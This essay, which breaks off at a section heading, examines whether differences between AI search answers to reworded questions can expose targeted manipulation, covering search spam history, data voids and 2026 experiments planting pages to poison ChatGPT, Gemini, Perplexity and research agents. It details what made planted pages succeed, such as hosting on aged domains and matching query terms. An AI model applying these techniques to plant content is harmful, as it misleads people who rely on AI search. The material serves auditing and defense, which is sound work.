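# Can differences between answers to reworded questions reveal targeted manipulation?

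## The idea and how an AI search engine turns a question into an answer

An AI search engine searches the web for a user's question and writes an answer from the pages it finds. Examples include ChatGPT with web search, Perplexity, Google's Gemini and the AI Overviews that appear above Google's ordinary results. Since the answers draw on public web pages, anyone who can publish a page has some chance of influencing them. *Planted content* is web text that someone publishes or alters to change the output of search engines or AI search engines. *Targeted manipulation* means planting content to change the answers to particular questions, or to particular wordings of one question.

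People who plant content often write it around the words they expect users to type. An auditor, such as a researcher, journalist or regulator, could therefore try to detect planted content by asking an engine a question in the expected wording, then in several near-identical wordings, and checking whether the answers differ.

Take an invented case. A city is arguing over a congestion charge, a fee for driving into the centre, and an auditor asks one engine:

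- Does a congestion charge hurt small shops?
- Do congestion charges harm small shops?
- Is a congestion charge bad for small shops?

The first and third answers are balanced, stating that studies disagree and that shopkeepers and transport planners read them differently. The second answer states flatly that such charges drive small shops out of business, and supports this with a figure from a campaign against the charge. This is a contested question, meaning that informed people or organised groups disagree about it. The auditor therefore has no answer key to show that the second answer is wrong, and can only observe that it differs from the other two.

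Three things could explain the odd one out. The campaign may have published a page under exactly the second wording, and the engine may have found it for that wording alone. The difference could also be due to chance. Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) found in *Ask Again* that two answers to an identical prompt named a different first item 32% of the time. Or the word "harm" may have led the engine to different but honest pages. The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) cites work in which minor rewording changed the sources of AI Overviews more than those of conventional search.

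A real campaign could also succeed equally often regardless of wording. Suppose its page gets into one answer in five. Then three runs (a run is one submission of one exact wording to one engine) will contain exactly one tainted answer with probability 3 × 0.2 × 0.8², or about 38%. The auditor would have found real manipulation but wrongly concluded that it targeted a particular wording. To tell these explanations apart, the auditor has to know where in the engine a change of wording can affect the answer.

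### From the user's words to the engine's queries

Wording can matter before any search takes place. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025), a study of baby care and pregnancy queries, found that whether Google showed an AI Overview was associated with the query's sentiment and question type. ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*. If one wording triggers a search and another does not, only the first answer can draw on web pages, including any planted recently. The second relies on what the model learned in training.

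When the engine does search, it rarely uses the user's exact words. OpenAI says its engine rewrites the question first, so one about new cancer drugs that target CCR8 might become "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". After seeing the first results, the engine may send narrower queries. Google's guidance for website owners calls its own version "query fan-out". If a user asks how to fix a weedy lawn, the engine might search for "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals" at the same time. Those two queries would return pages that favor rather different approaches, so on a contested question the choice of queries alone can bias the evidence the engine collects.

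*Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT rarely searched for the user's exact question. The study read the data stream behind ChatGPT's web interface between March and July 2026. The exact question was among the searches in 5.5% of runs with GPT-5.2 Instant, and in none of the observable runs with three later settings. One of those, GPT-5.4 Thinking, averaged 11.8 queries over 3.2 rounds of searching. For questions in Chinese, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant searched only in English in 67% and 70% of runs, so a fine distinction between two Chinese synonyms is unlikely to be preserved in those searches.

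So a page that copies the expected question word for word matches a string the engine almost never searches for. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, ran 651 questions about US home internet through the programming interfaces (APIs) of two engines. ChatGPT split each question into about four keyword-style queries and kept 43% of its words, while Gemini wrote about three fuller sub-questions that stayed closer to the original. Both engines wrote new queries each time. Between two runs of the same question on the same day, ChatGPT's queries had a Jaccard similarity of only 2.7% (the number of items two sets share, divided by the number of distinct items across both). The study used small models and commercial questions, so the results might differ for political questions in the consumer app.

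Rewriting can therefore erase the difference between wordings, if questions with "hurt" and "harm" both become the query *congestion charge retail impact study*. It can also add differences unrelated to the wording, because the same question can produce different queries on each run. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues ran each prompt fifty times per engine and country. ChatGPT used the same search query for all fifty runs in 2 of 400 batches, while Perplexity did so in 298. Yet Perplexity's answers were no more consistent than ChatGPT's, so repeating the same query does not guarantee the same answer.

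A little algebra keeps the two effects apart. *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (2026) splits the change in a citation rate between two dates into a part that comes from new queries and a part that arises with the queries held fixed, and the same split works for two wordings. Let $\theta_w$ be the chance that an answer to wording $w$ carries the planted claim, let $h_w$ be that chance for a given set of engine queries, and let $E_w$ average over the query sets that the engine writes for $w$. For a targeted wording $b$ and a comparison wording $a$,

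$$\theta_b - \theta_a = (E_b - E_a)[h_b] + E_a[h_b - h_a].$$

The first term is the part of the gap caused by different searches. It is zero if the engine writes the same mix of queries for both wordings, however much the queries vary from run to run. The second term is the gap that remains when the searches are the same, because the model still reads the user's words when it writes the answer.

### Finding the pages

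The queries then go to a retrieval system, which can match pages by words or by meaning. *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers* (Velev and Spitz, 2026) describes both methods. Lexical retrieval scores a page by the terms it shares with the query. The classic formula, BM25, weights those terms by statistics such as how often they occur. Dense retrieval uses a language model to turn the query and the page into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and scores the page by how similar its embedding is to the query's. A page about "retail closures after road pricing" can match a query about congestion charges and small shops even if they share no words. Many systems combine the two methods, and *CeQe* (2026) describes this hybrid as the default when a language model answers from retrieved documents.

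Rewording a query hurts lexical retrieval more than dense retrieval. When *DocRetriever* (2026) rephrased the queries in its benchmark, lexical retrieval lost about 8% of its performance and dense retrieval about 4%. Velev and Spitz also note that dense retrievers are sensitive to linguistic variation.

Under lexical matching, someone planting content benefits from using the words they expect in the query. Under meaning-based matching, they benefit from staying on topic, so the page can also reach users who phrase the question differently. This wider reach makes the campaign harder for an auditor to detect by comparing answers, because the page can also turn up for the comparison wordings. Chen and Koudas found that closeness in meaning to the engine's queries mattered more than shared words in ChatGPT's rankings, although neither explained much of the order. Gemini cited pages more often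 when their titles were closer to users' questions (16.8% more citations per standard deviation, comparing pages of the same website). ChatGPT showed no such effect, which Chen and Koudas attributed to its rewriting of users' questions.

*Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (2026) found that a language model rewriting finance questions for search replaced at least one word in about 96% of queries, whether the search results then got worse, got better or stayed the same. These three groups differed in whether the new words were closer to the vocabulary of the documents or further from it. A campaign that guesses the rewriter's words could gain under every wording of a question, while one that guesses only the user's words may gain nothing.

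Google tells publishers that its systems can match a query to pages that don't contain its exact words, and that making a separate page for every variation of a search breaks its spam policy if the main purpose is to manipulate rankings or AI answers. This guidance is weak evidence that such pages are useless, because Google has an interest in publishers believing that they are.

### Choosing pages and writing the answer

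Most retrieved pages don't reach the answer. In the replay by Chen and Koudas, ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question and cited 3. It cited 43.8% of the pages it ranked first and 3.5% of those it ranked eleventh to twentieth. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) points out that re-ranking and limits on how much text the model can take in remove more candidates. A planted page therefore has to rank near the top, and a small shift in rank, whether from a changed query or for no clear reason, can add it to the answer or remove it.

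*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the whole path with an invented supplement called Ulvexa. A promoter recommends it in a parents' forum and publishes a few pages about it. A parent then asks an engine whether Ulvexa is safe for children. The engine finds only the promoter's pages because nobody else has written about the name (a data void), and the parent reads a confident answer with citations. The promoter didn't control the exact question, but the forum post made it very likely to include one unusual word. Our congestion-charge campaign has a harder job because newspapers, universities and city governments are competing for the same few places.

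The user's wording matters again when the model writes its answer, because it influences how the model reads the evidence. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) tested health questions with retrieved documents. Answers matched the truth most often when the question leaned towards it, less often when the question was neutral, and least often when it leaned the other way. Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *FramingQA*, found a similar pattern in nine open models that answered multiple-choice questions about fixed legal, medical and financial cases. Accuracy was 70% to 90% when the question named the right option and 48% to 62% when it named a wrong one.

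By contrast, Chen and Koudas gave the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini fixed product descriptions and found that rewording the question changed the models' rankings little more than repeating it did. These results may be compatible, since the first two studies used leading questions and the third asked for a ranking. They suggest that neutral rewording changes the answer less at this stage than leading rewording does.

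An auditor can see only part of this process. *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* reports that most of the sources ChatGPT credits lie outside the search results its interface exposes. Chen and Koudas, who used the API, found all 22,315 cited addresses among the pages the engine had retrieved. The difference is probably that the consumer interface shows less of the search. Whatever the reason, an auditor of the consumer product will often be unable to trace a suspicious sentence back to the query that brought it in.

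### Paraphrase and reframing

The evidence on leading questions makes it essential to distinguish paraphrases from reframings. A *paraphrase* keeps a question's meaning, presuppositions and scope, while a *reframing* changes a loaded term, a presupposition or the scope, so a different answer may be right.

"Does a congestion charge hurt small shops?" and "Do congestion charges harm small shops?" are paraphrases. "Why are congestion charges killing the high street?" is a reframing of the first question, because it presupposes the damage and widens it from small shops to a whole street. An engine that responds to the reframed question with a list of ways charges hurt trade may only be answering what the user asked.

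Researchers do not always draw the line here. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) counts as paraphrase both changing "best CRM" to "top CRM" and changing "CRM" to "AI CRM" (a CRM is software for managing customer relations). The first change keeps the same request, but the second asks for different products, so a good engine would not give identical answers. Some cases are hard to classify. Kim and colleagues treat "Is this A?" and "This is A, correct?" as equivalent, though many listeners would think the speaker of the second wants a yes.

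Manipulators have also targeted reframings. Guerra and colleagues recall that in 2018, searches for "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" initially led to separate clusters of pages with different ideological slants. Auditors will miss such cases unless they test loaded wordings, but they must then expect differences between the answers that manipulation didn't cause.

### Live retrieval and training data

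Everything above concerns content that someone places for live retrieval, which the engine finds when a user asks a question. People can also publish text in the hope that AI companies will train future models on it. Guerra and colleagues do not study this second route, which would leave quite different traces from the first.

A page written for live retrieval can affect answers quickly. On the established domain that Guerra and colleagues used, search engines indexed new pages within two days. The page may also appear as a link under the answer. A claim that enters through training can appear only in a new model, and it comes with no link because the model produces it from memory. In Chen and Koudas's data, 46% of ChatGPT's mentions of brands that the user had not named had no cited page behind them. Most of these mentions presumably reflect the ordinary fame of large companies rather than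 planted claims. Comparing wordings is poorly suited to finding a claim learned in training, because the claim would plausibly affect the answers to every wording of a question unless the training text tied it to one particular phrase.

The two routes can also interact, because what a model picked up in training can influence which live pages it finds. When ChatGPT's model would name a brand in answer to a question without searching, the engine included that brand in its search queries in 67% of cases, compared with 11% otherwise. Chen and Koudas suggest that a publisher might exploit both routes together, but they have not tested this.

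### Four conditions

Differences between answers to reworded questions can reveal targeted manipulation of live retrieval only if four conditions hold. Whether each one holds is still an open question.

1. Does the manipulation affect some wordings more than others? A page that reaches every paraphrase equally moves all the answers together and leaves no gap.
2. Does the auditor try at least one affected wording and one unaffected wording? The campaign knows which words it chose. The auditor has to guess, and may pick only wordings that the planted page misses, or only ones that it catches.
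3. Is ordinary variation smaller than the effect? Ordinary variation covers the differences between answers that arise without manipulation, from chance, retrieval or wording. The auditor is looking for a wording-specific shift, a change in the answers to one wording beyond the ordinary variation among its paraphrases.
4. Can the auditor exclude innocent causes? An honest article may happen to use the words of one question. ChatGPT can also draw on a user's approximate location and saved memories when it rewrites a query, so two people who compare answers from their own accounts may be comparing their accounts.

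## How search manipulation came to be tied to particular words

The first of these conditions, that manipulation affects some wordings more than others, was almost automatically true of early web search. The search engines of the mid-1990s ranked pages largely by counting words. A simple version of the rule gives page $p$ this score for query $q$:

$$s(q,p)=\sum_{t\in q} f(t,p)\,\log_{10}\frac{N}{n_t}.$$

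Here $f(t,p)$ is the number of times the word $t$ appears on the page, $N$ is the number of pages in the index, and $n_t$ is the number of pages that contain $t$, so a rare word counts for more than a common one. The formula ignores synonyms. Suppose one page in a hundred contains "harm", and a campaigner writes a page that repeats it fifty times. The page scores 100 points for "harm" when someone asks whether congestion charges harm small shops, but nothing for "hurt" when someone asks whether the charges hurt small shops. An auditor who compared the two wordings in 1996 would have had a good chance of seeing the difference.

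### Four ways to aim at a phrase

The crudest technique was keyword stuffing, or filling a page with search terms. Some site owners hid these words from readers by setting them in white type on a white background. Searchers could avoid a page stuffed with a single term by slightly rewording their query, but adding synonyms to the page was easy, and by 1996 site operators were loading pages with hundreds of terms. Google's current example of keyword stuffing is an advertisement for app store credit that includes, within a few lines, references to "unlimited" credit and "limitless" credits and a warning that other sites' credit "for $0" is fake.

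One remedy was to limit the reward for repetition. BM25, the word-matching formula mentioned earlier, replaces the raw count $f$ with $f(k+1)/(f+k)$ for a page of average length. With $k=1.2$, a common setting, one occurrence scores 1, fifty score about 2.15, and the score stays below 2.2 however often the word is repeated. Google also changed its rankings to penalise keyword-stuffed pages, notably in 2003 and 2011.

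Doorway pages are pages with little content that rank for a query and pass the visitor on to the real destination. A doorway built for one query could easily fail to rank for a reworded one, so spammers built many. Google defines doorway abuse as creating sites or pages "to rank for specific, similar search queries", which fits building a page for each paraphrase. Comparing wordings works poorly against this technique. If a campaign has one doorway for "hurt" and another for "harm", both queries lead to the same place and the auditor sees agreement. The shared destination would be a better clue than any difference between the results. Google demoted or removed sites that used doorways, and in 2006 it removed BMW's German website from its results for this reason.

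Other site owners registered the query itself as a web address, such as congestion-charges-harm-shops.com. Search engines gave some weight to words in the address, and people who link to a site often use its name as the text of the link. Each address holds only one wording and each new one costs a registration fee, so the site would usually have lost this advantage when the query was reworded. In 2012 Google changed its ranking to demote low-quality sites whose addresses exactly matched a query. It expected the change to noticeably affect 0.6% of English-language queries in the United States.

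The last technique relied on other people's pages. The clickable words of a link, known as its anchor text, often describe the page it leads to, and Google used them as evidence of what that page was about. People running a campaign could therefore agree on a phrase and spread links that used it. This might also affect queries that shared only some of the phrase's words, but not queries that shared none. Spammers again covered several variants at once, as in Google's example of a forum signature that reads "paul's pizza san diego pizza best pizza san diego". Google introduced a tag that lets a site mark links it does not endorse, and it now lists links with optimised anchor text among its examples of spam.

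### "Miserable failure"

The best-known link campaign began in 2003, when bloggers started linking the words "miserable failure" to the official White House biography of President George W. Bush. This kind of prank became known as a Google bomb. The biography didn't need to contain the phrase. Once enough pages had used the phrase as anchor text for links to the biography, Google treated the biography as a good result for the phrase and ranked it first.

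The effect also spread to related queries. By June 2005 the biography ranked first on both Google and Yahoo for "miserable" alone and for "failure" alone. In September 2006 it still ranked first for "failure" on Yahoo and MSN, and second on Ask. In a French campaign, opponents of a copyright bill linked *ministre blanchisseur* ("laundering minister") to an article about a minister's conviction for money laundering, and eventually a search for *ministre* alone also brought up a report of the conviction near the top.

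Each link evidently counted towards its separate words as well as towards the phrase, so what an audit would find depends on the wording chosen for comparison. An auditor who checked "miserable failure" against "failure" would have found the same odd result for both, and might have concluded that nothing about the wording was special. A query such as "wretched flop" shares no word with the links, so they could not have raised the biography in its results, which would probably have differed from those for "miserable failure".

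Google at first declined to alter the results by hand, saying that such pranks did not affect the overall quality of its search. In January 2007 it changed its algorithm instead. Matt Cutts, who led its web-spam team, said that the bombs had not been a high priority, but people had begun to think the results were Google's own opinion. After the change, searches for "miserable failure" typically returned articles and discussions about the prank. An auditor comparing similar phrases in February 2007 would still have found that this one gave different results and had a history of manipulation, but the manipulation no longer caused the difference.

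### Contests over invented phrases

Search results for real queries always include honest pages, which make manipulation harder to isolate. A 2004 contest avoided this problem by using a phrase that appeared nowhere on the web. Nieman Lab's *Watch your language* (2019) describes how a company called DarkBlue challenged people to rank first on Google for "nigritude ultramarine", a play on its name. Search specialists then spread the phrase across the web and bought hyphenated domain names, and new pages entered Google's listings daily. The blogger Anil Dash won with a single post under that headline, which he asked readers to link to. The post still ranked first fifteen years later.

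Practically every page competing for this phrase existed because of the contest, so the manipulation was tied almost entirely to that wording. The ordinary equivalent, "dark blue", already had a vast number of unrelated pages, and a few weeks of effort on the invented phrase could hardly have affected its search results. Google also relied on a lack of unrelated pages in December 2010, when it planted results for nonsense queries to test whether Bing was copying it.

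The contest is a poor model for a disputed question, though, because an invented phrase has no established paraphrases to compare it with. Dash's victory also suggests that manipulation can be hard to recognise by its methods. The specialists complained that Dash had won through an existing readership rather than skill, and the winning links came from people who knew what they were linking to and wanted to help.

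### Data voids

Manipulators with political aims exploited the same lack of content. Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, called it a data void and developed the idea with danah boyd, a researcher at Microsoft. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) defines the term as a search term for which the relevant data is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". One example is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people. Hardly anyone searched for it on Bing in February 2018, and automatically generated pages filled most of the first page of results. Someone could have reached that page with little effort by writing new pages that included the town's name. Fewer than 3% of Bing queries led anyone to look at the second page.

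An empty term is useless to a manipulator until people search for it. Golebiewski and boyd describe manipulators preparing the pages first and then advertising the phrase, for instance by mentioning it on talk radio or slipping it into Wikipedia. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, boyd contrasts these manipulators, who were building a whole body of content around a term, with companies that claim a unique name to bring visitors to one website. Advertising a phrase leaves traces outside the search engine, so an auditor doesn't have to guess the phrase from nothing.

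The expanded edition of Golebiewski and boyd's *Data Voids*, published in October 2019, distinguishes five kinds of void: breaking news, strategic new terms, outdated terms, fragmented concepts and problematic queries.

In November 2017 a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, a place that almost nobody had searched for before. Far-right activists posted on Twitter and Reddit to connect the town, and then the gunman's name, with Antifa, a loose movement of left-wing activists. Golebiewski and boyd recount that the far-right activists influenced the first page of results and got "Antifa" into the search suggestions within hours. They also pressed journalists to ask about a connection. Newsweek reported on the rumour under a headline that ended "According to Far-Right Media", but search engines cut off the ending, leaving a statement that Antifa was responsible. Rewording the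 query would have helped little, because any sensible query about the shooting contained the name of the town. Repeating the same query a few days later would have revealed more, since legitimate news eventually fills this kind of gap in the results.

**Strategic new terms.** After the school shooting at Sandy Hook in 2012, members of conspiracy forums called the grieving parents and survivors "crisis actors" and spent years producing material that used the term. In 2018 a CNN presenter asked a survivor of the Parkland school shooting about the claim, intending to let the student deny it. Viewers searched for the term and found the forum members' material. According to the passage that Nieman Lab quotes from the 2019 report, conspiratorial content came first in nearly every search context until debunking videos began to overtake it. In such cases the results depend strongly on the wording,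 but the term itself contains the accusation. Replacing "crisis actor" with a neutral word changes the question, so the comparison is between differently framed questions.

**Outdated terms.** Writers may abandon a term long before people stop searching for it. *Agnotology and Epistemological Fragmentation* (boyd, 2019), a talk to librarians, mentions "social justice" as a term that others had left behind and opponents had taken over. A student who searched for it on YouTube would first find a video from PragerU, a conservative organisation, presenting the idea as a fabrication. This example fits less well than the others, because people on the left plainly still used the words, but explanatory videos were missing from YouTube, where students were looking.

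**Problematic queries.** Some queries return bad results because most of the pages written for them come from bad sources. One was "did the Holocaust happen", which Holocaust deniers have far more reason than historians to use as a title. The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that combats antisemitism, began publishing pages to provide better results, as boyd explained in *danah boyd Closing Keynote NISO Plus 2020* (2023), the recording of a talk from February 2020.

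The most serious case that Golebiewski and boyd discuss shows how manipulators can respond to such a repair. The white supremacist who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015 wrote that his radicalisation began with a Google search for "black on white crime", which led first to a white supremacist group's website. Few people outside that movement had used the phrase on web pages. After the murders, news coverage added other material to the results. White nationalists then moved to "white victims of crimes by blacks", which again led searchers to racist and inaccurate content. They knew that repairing the results for one phrase had left similar phrases open to manipulation. Comparing results for near-identical phrases would have detected this manipulation, provided the auditor had thought of the new phrase.

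### Fragmented concepts

The remaining kind of void, fragmented concepts, is the most relevant to reworded questions because it involves two names for one topic. Golebiewski and boyd describe manipulators who break the connections between related ideas and build separate clusters of content around different political frames. People who use different terms for similar topics then end up in "an entirely different sphere of information", as the Resource Centre on Media Freedom quotes from their report.

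In boyd's example of the Vatican searches, mentioned earlier, "Vatican pedophiles" brought up entirely different content on YouTube from "Vatican sexual abuse". According to boyd, the search engine looks for the query's terms within the content, so if two groups of authors use different vocabularies, a query in one vocabulary never reaches the other group's content. Neither group has to outrank the other, because each can be the best available match for its own words.

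The example is limited evidence. In the talk, boyd gave no count of shared videos and already called the case slightly outdated. The two searches also aren't paraphrases. "Pedophiles" refers to offenders and implies that the victims were children, while "sexual abuse" refers to acts and includes adult victims, so the results should differ somewhat even without manipulation.

"Death tax" and "estate tax" are a better-matched pair, because they are differently slanted names for the same American tax on what people leave when they die. boyd cites "death tax" among the terms that the political consultant Frank Luntz promoted in the 1990s by having congressional staff push a chosen phrase through the news media each week. Opponents of the tax are more likely to call it the "death tax" when they write about it, so a word-matching search engine could return differently slanted pages for the two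 names even if no one had planted a page for that purpose.

In 2004, a Google search for "Jew" returned an antisemitic website at the top. Google explained that searches for "Judaism" or "Jewish people" gave informative results, and that the difference arose because antisemitic writers often used "Jew" while Jewish organisations tended to write "Jewish". The activist Daniel Sieradski then asked blog readers to link the word "Jew" to the Wikipedia article on Jews, and the campaign pushed the antisemitic site out of first place. This deliberate manipulation made the results for related terms more alike, whereas an auditor looking for gaps would expect manipulation to make them differ.

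Searchers also contribute to the separation. *Data Voids and Echo Chambers* (Tripodi and Moeller) describes research by the sociologist Francesca Tripodi into how people's worldviews shape the keywords they choose, which determine the results they get. A person who already distrusts the tax is presumably more likely to search for the hostile name and find pages that support that view.

An auditor can still learn something by comparing wordings within each vocabulary as well as between them. Suppose the answers to "Is the death tax unfair?" and "Is the death tax unjust?" share one slant, and the answers to "Is the estate tax unfair?" and "Is the estate tax unjust?" share another. That pattern suggests two bodies of content, but doesn't show who built them. If only the answer to "Is the death tax unjust?" differs from the others, a page written for that wording becomes a more plausible explanation.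 Only this second pattern would be a wording-specific shift as the term is used here, and only if ordinary variation couldn't explain it.

Search companies found fragmented concepts especially hard to deal with. The 2019 report, in the passage that Nieman Lab quotes, rates problematic queries and forgotten terms as much easier to address than strategic terms or breaking news, and says fragmented concepts raise "a myriad of more challenging questions". To merge the results for two politically charged names, an engineer must decide that the names mean the same thing, and people who insist on one name often do so because they think the meanings differ. Diggit Magazine's *Data voids* quotes Golebiewski and boyd as saying that any decision designers make about such content is itself political.

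### How researchers detected search spam

Computer scientists who worked on search spam mostly examined the pages rather than the wording of queries. In 2006 Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues trained a classifier on features of a page's text, such as the length of its title and how far a file-compression program could shrink it. Pages stuffed with keywords are repetitive, so they compress unusually well. Among 17,168 pages that people had judged by hand, the classifier found 2,037 of the 2,364 spam pages, or 86%. It wrongly flagged 199 of the 14,804 legitimate pages, or about 1.3%.

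In 2004, Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen proposed another method, TrustRank, which uses links to separate reputable sites from spam. Experts approve a small set of reputable sites, and an algorithm passes trust from those sites along their links, on the reasoning that good sites seldom link to spam. Starting from fewer than 200 approved sites, the method could filter out spam from a significant part of the web.

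Research on cloaking used the method closest to an audit by rewording. A cloaked site shows one page to the search engine's crawler and another to human visitors, so researchers fetched the same address as a crawler and as a browser and compared the copies. But legitimate pages also change between visits, as news and advertisements rotate. To account for this, Chellapilla and Chickering (2006) fetched several copies each way and measured the difference between crawler and browser copies relative to the difference between copies fetched the same way. An auditor of AI answers needs a similar ratio, which measures the difference between answers to different wordings relative to the difference between repeated answers to the same wording.

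They also showed that the choice of query matters. Their 10,000 queries included popular ones, identified from search logs, and commercially valuable ones, identified from clicks on advertisements. Of the cloaked addresses that turned up, 73% were spam for the popular queries and over 98% for the valuable ones. Cloaking was therefore much stronger evidence of spam where someone stood to make money.

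None of these three projects compared the results of reworded queries. They had little reason to, since a researcher who can inspect the page and its links doesn't need to infer manipulation from the ranking. Later research on data voids focuses more on queries. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (Robertson, Williams and colleagues, 2025) used 1.4 million unique queries that people had shared on social media to examine when Google placed a warning banner above the results. The banners are for results that Google considers low in quality, low in relevance or rapidly changing. A collection of that size can show where voids occur, but isolating the effect of wording would require sets of matched paraphrases. The clearest direct comparison in this literature is still the Vatican example, which consists of two searches.

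### From matching words to matching meaning

Meanwhile search engines were reducing the reliance on exact words that all these techniques had exploited. Google's Hummingbird update in 2013 moved its ranking towards the meaning of the whole query. In 2019 Google added BERT, a language model that interprets each word using the words around it. A page written for "harm" could now rank for "hurt" as well, so an auditor could learn less from comparing the two wordings than they would have in 1996.

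Even when a search engine matches by meaning, a small change of wording can matter. One of Google's examples for BERT was a query about a Brazilian traveller to the United States who needs a visa. The older system didn't account for the importance of "to" and returned pages for Americans travelling to Brazil, while the newer one could distinguish the two directions. A good engine should therefore change its results less when a synonym is swapped and more when a small word alters the question, so a difference in the second case may be a sign that the system is working properly.

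Exact words also still matter when a term has no established meaning to match. A new slogan or an invented product name has few related terms, so a search for it mainly returns pages by the people who have written about it. This is why AI search answers about the fictitious supplement in the study by Guerra and colleagues were so easy to manipulate.

### Google's policy for AI answers

Google's spam policies now define spam to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) dates the change to May 15, 2026 (AI Mode is Google's conversational form of search). Google described the change as a clarification and added no new rules. The sections on keyword stuffing, doorway abuse and link spam therefore apply to attempts to influence an AI answer as well as attempts to rank first.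 Google looks for violations with automated systems and, where needed, human reviewers, and it may demote an offending site or remove it from the results.

The policy covers Google Search and does not bind ChatGPT or Perplexity. It prohibits deception and manipulative techniques, so a campaign group that publishes one well-written, openly partisan page about congestion charges has not obviously broken it, even if the page changes an answer. An auditor may well break the same policies, because they forbid sending automated queries to Google without express permission, and automation is the natural way to run hundreds of rewordings of a question.

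## How far content planted for AI search depends on the user's wording

Two experiments from 2026 give the best evidence on whether planted content still depends on the user's wording. Guerra and colleagues published pages about invented subjects and asked AI search engines questions that always contained the planted words. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) simulated a change to one existing page and put many wordings of ordinary questions to research software. Planted text got into the answers fairly often in both experiments. The most likely explanation is that the appearance of planted content in an answer can depend heavily on one unusual term but only weakly on the phrasing around it, although neither experiment tested this directly.

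### Fifty-six invented narratives

Guerra and colleagues drafted 90 harmless false claims about business, health, law, politics and technology, modelled on the five kinds of data void. They kept 56 after checking that ChatGPT found little about them on the web or, when a claim renamed a familiar concept, found only material about the original concept. One claim, attached to the Singapore Airshow 2026, was that small aircraft are always red. Another renamed two-factor authentication "dual-proof login".

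The researchers then had ChatGPT write one page of 700 to 1,000 words for each claim, with the planted term or framing in the page's title. Every page also contained distinctive invented details, such as the name of a fictitious professor, so that the researchers could recognise the page's influence in an answer that didn't link to it. Before publishing the pages, they asked ChatGPT about 23 of the claims. It denied 17 of them and related the other six to real concepts.

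Twenty-five days after publication, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each of the 56 claims in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, which produced 504 answers. They counted an answer as a success if it cited the page, repeated its content without a link, or only listed it as a source. Of the 504 answers, 156 (31%) were successes, and 144 of those both used the page and linked to it.

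The website that hosted the page mattered most. The 20 pages on a domain more than six years old succeeded in 101 of 180 answers (56%). Another 21 pages, on new domains that the researchers had submitted to Google, succeeded in 55 of 189 (29%). The last 15 were on new domains that nobody had submitted, and they appeared in none of 135 answers, so an auditor can't detect a failed attempt of this kind, however the question is worded.

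The engines also differed in how often they used the same pages. Gemini used pages on the old domain in 78% of answers and pages on the submitted new domains in only 14%, while ChatGPT's rates were 38% and 43%. An auditor who asked Gemini one wording and ChatGPT another could easily mistake a difference between the engines for an effect of wording.

The counts for individual pages show that success also varied with the kind of claim. False claims attached to recent events succeeded in 49% of answers, invented terms in 33%, repurposed outdated terms in 29%, new names for familiar concepts in 27%, and questions that presupposed a conspiracy in 19%. After adjustment for hosting and other factors, claims about recent events did better than average, conspiracy questions did worse, and the other three kinds were statistically indistinguishable from the average. Guerra and colleagues suggest that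 engines favour recent material and handle loaded questions cautiously, but they did not test either explanation.

### Tone and extra keywords

Asking sceptically gave little protection. The planted page succeeded in 57 of 168 answers to excited questions (34%), 52 of 168 to neutral ones (31%) and 47 of 168 to sceptical ones (28%), and these differences were not statistically significant. The data ruled out any tone doubling or halving the odds of success relative to the average, but did not rule out that excited or sceptical questions changed them by a factor of 1.5.

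Tone affected how the engines presented the planted material. Among the 149 answers that used it, the engines added a warning or hedging language in 18 of 44 answers to sceptical questions (41%), compared with 8 of 50 answers to neutral ones (16%). An auditor who scored only the stance of the answers might therefore see a gap between the sceptical and neutral wordings, even though the planted page had reached both about equally often. That gap would come from reframing the question and would not show that anyone had targeted the neutral wording.

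Adding words from the planted page had a somewhat larger effect. The researchers used software to find the two-word phrases closest in meaning to each page, then had ChatGPT rewrite the neutral question to include the top two. For example, "Why are governments using 5G towers to push people to rural areas?" became a longer question that also mentioned "relocation" and "rural development". Success rose from 52 to 65 of 168 answers (31.0% to 38.7%), with increases on all three engines. Asking the engines to look for newer discussions raised it only to 57, with no increase on ChatGPT.

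Guerra and colleagues give no significance test for the 13 additional successes, but their repeated runs allow a rough check. Between the last two daily runs, the outcome changed for 26 of the 168 combinations of claim and engine, although the questions stayed the same. If such changes were independent and equally likely in either direction, the net change between two sets of answers would have a standard deviation of √26, or about 5. A gain of 13 would then be hard to attribute to chance. But assuming independence probably understates the variation, because three engines answering about the same page will often succeed or fail together.

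Even if the gain is real, it isn't evidence that repeating the user's words on a page still works as it did in 1996. In a separate analysis of ChatGPT's searches, the odds of retrieval were 63% lower for pages that repeated the main query terms unnaturally often, though this estimate was only just statistically significant. Pages that used technical terms accurately had more than twice the odds of retrieval of other pages. These are correlations across existing pages, so other differences between the pages may explain part of them.

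For an auditor, the experiment's main limitation is that every question contained the planted term or premise. Guerra and colleagues assumed a campaign had already taught users what to ask, and deliberately left out broad questions such as "What supplements are safe for my kids?" Their results therefore show the effect of adding more of the campaign's vocabulary to a question, but not of leaving it out.

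The new names for familiar concepts would be the natural place to test this. One planted page called informed consent a "Procedural Risk Acknowledgment Protocol" and succeeded in six of nine answers, but the researchers never asked about informed consent under its usual name. If they had, the planted page would have competed with a vast number of medical and legal pages and would presumably have disappeared from the answers. In that case, the planted content would have caused a large gap between answers about the same concept.

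### One altered page and many wordings

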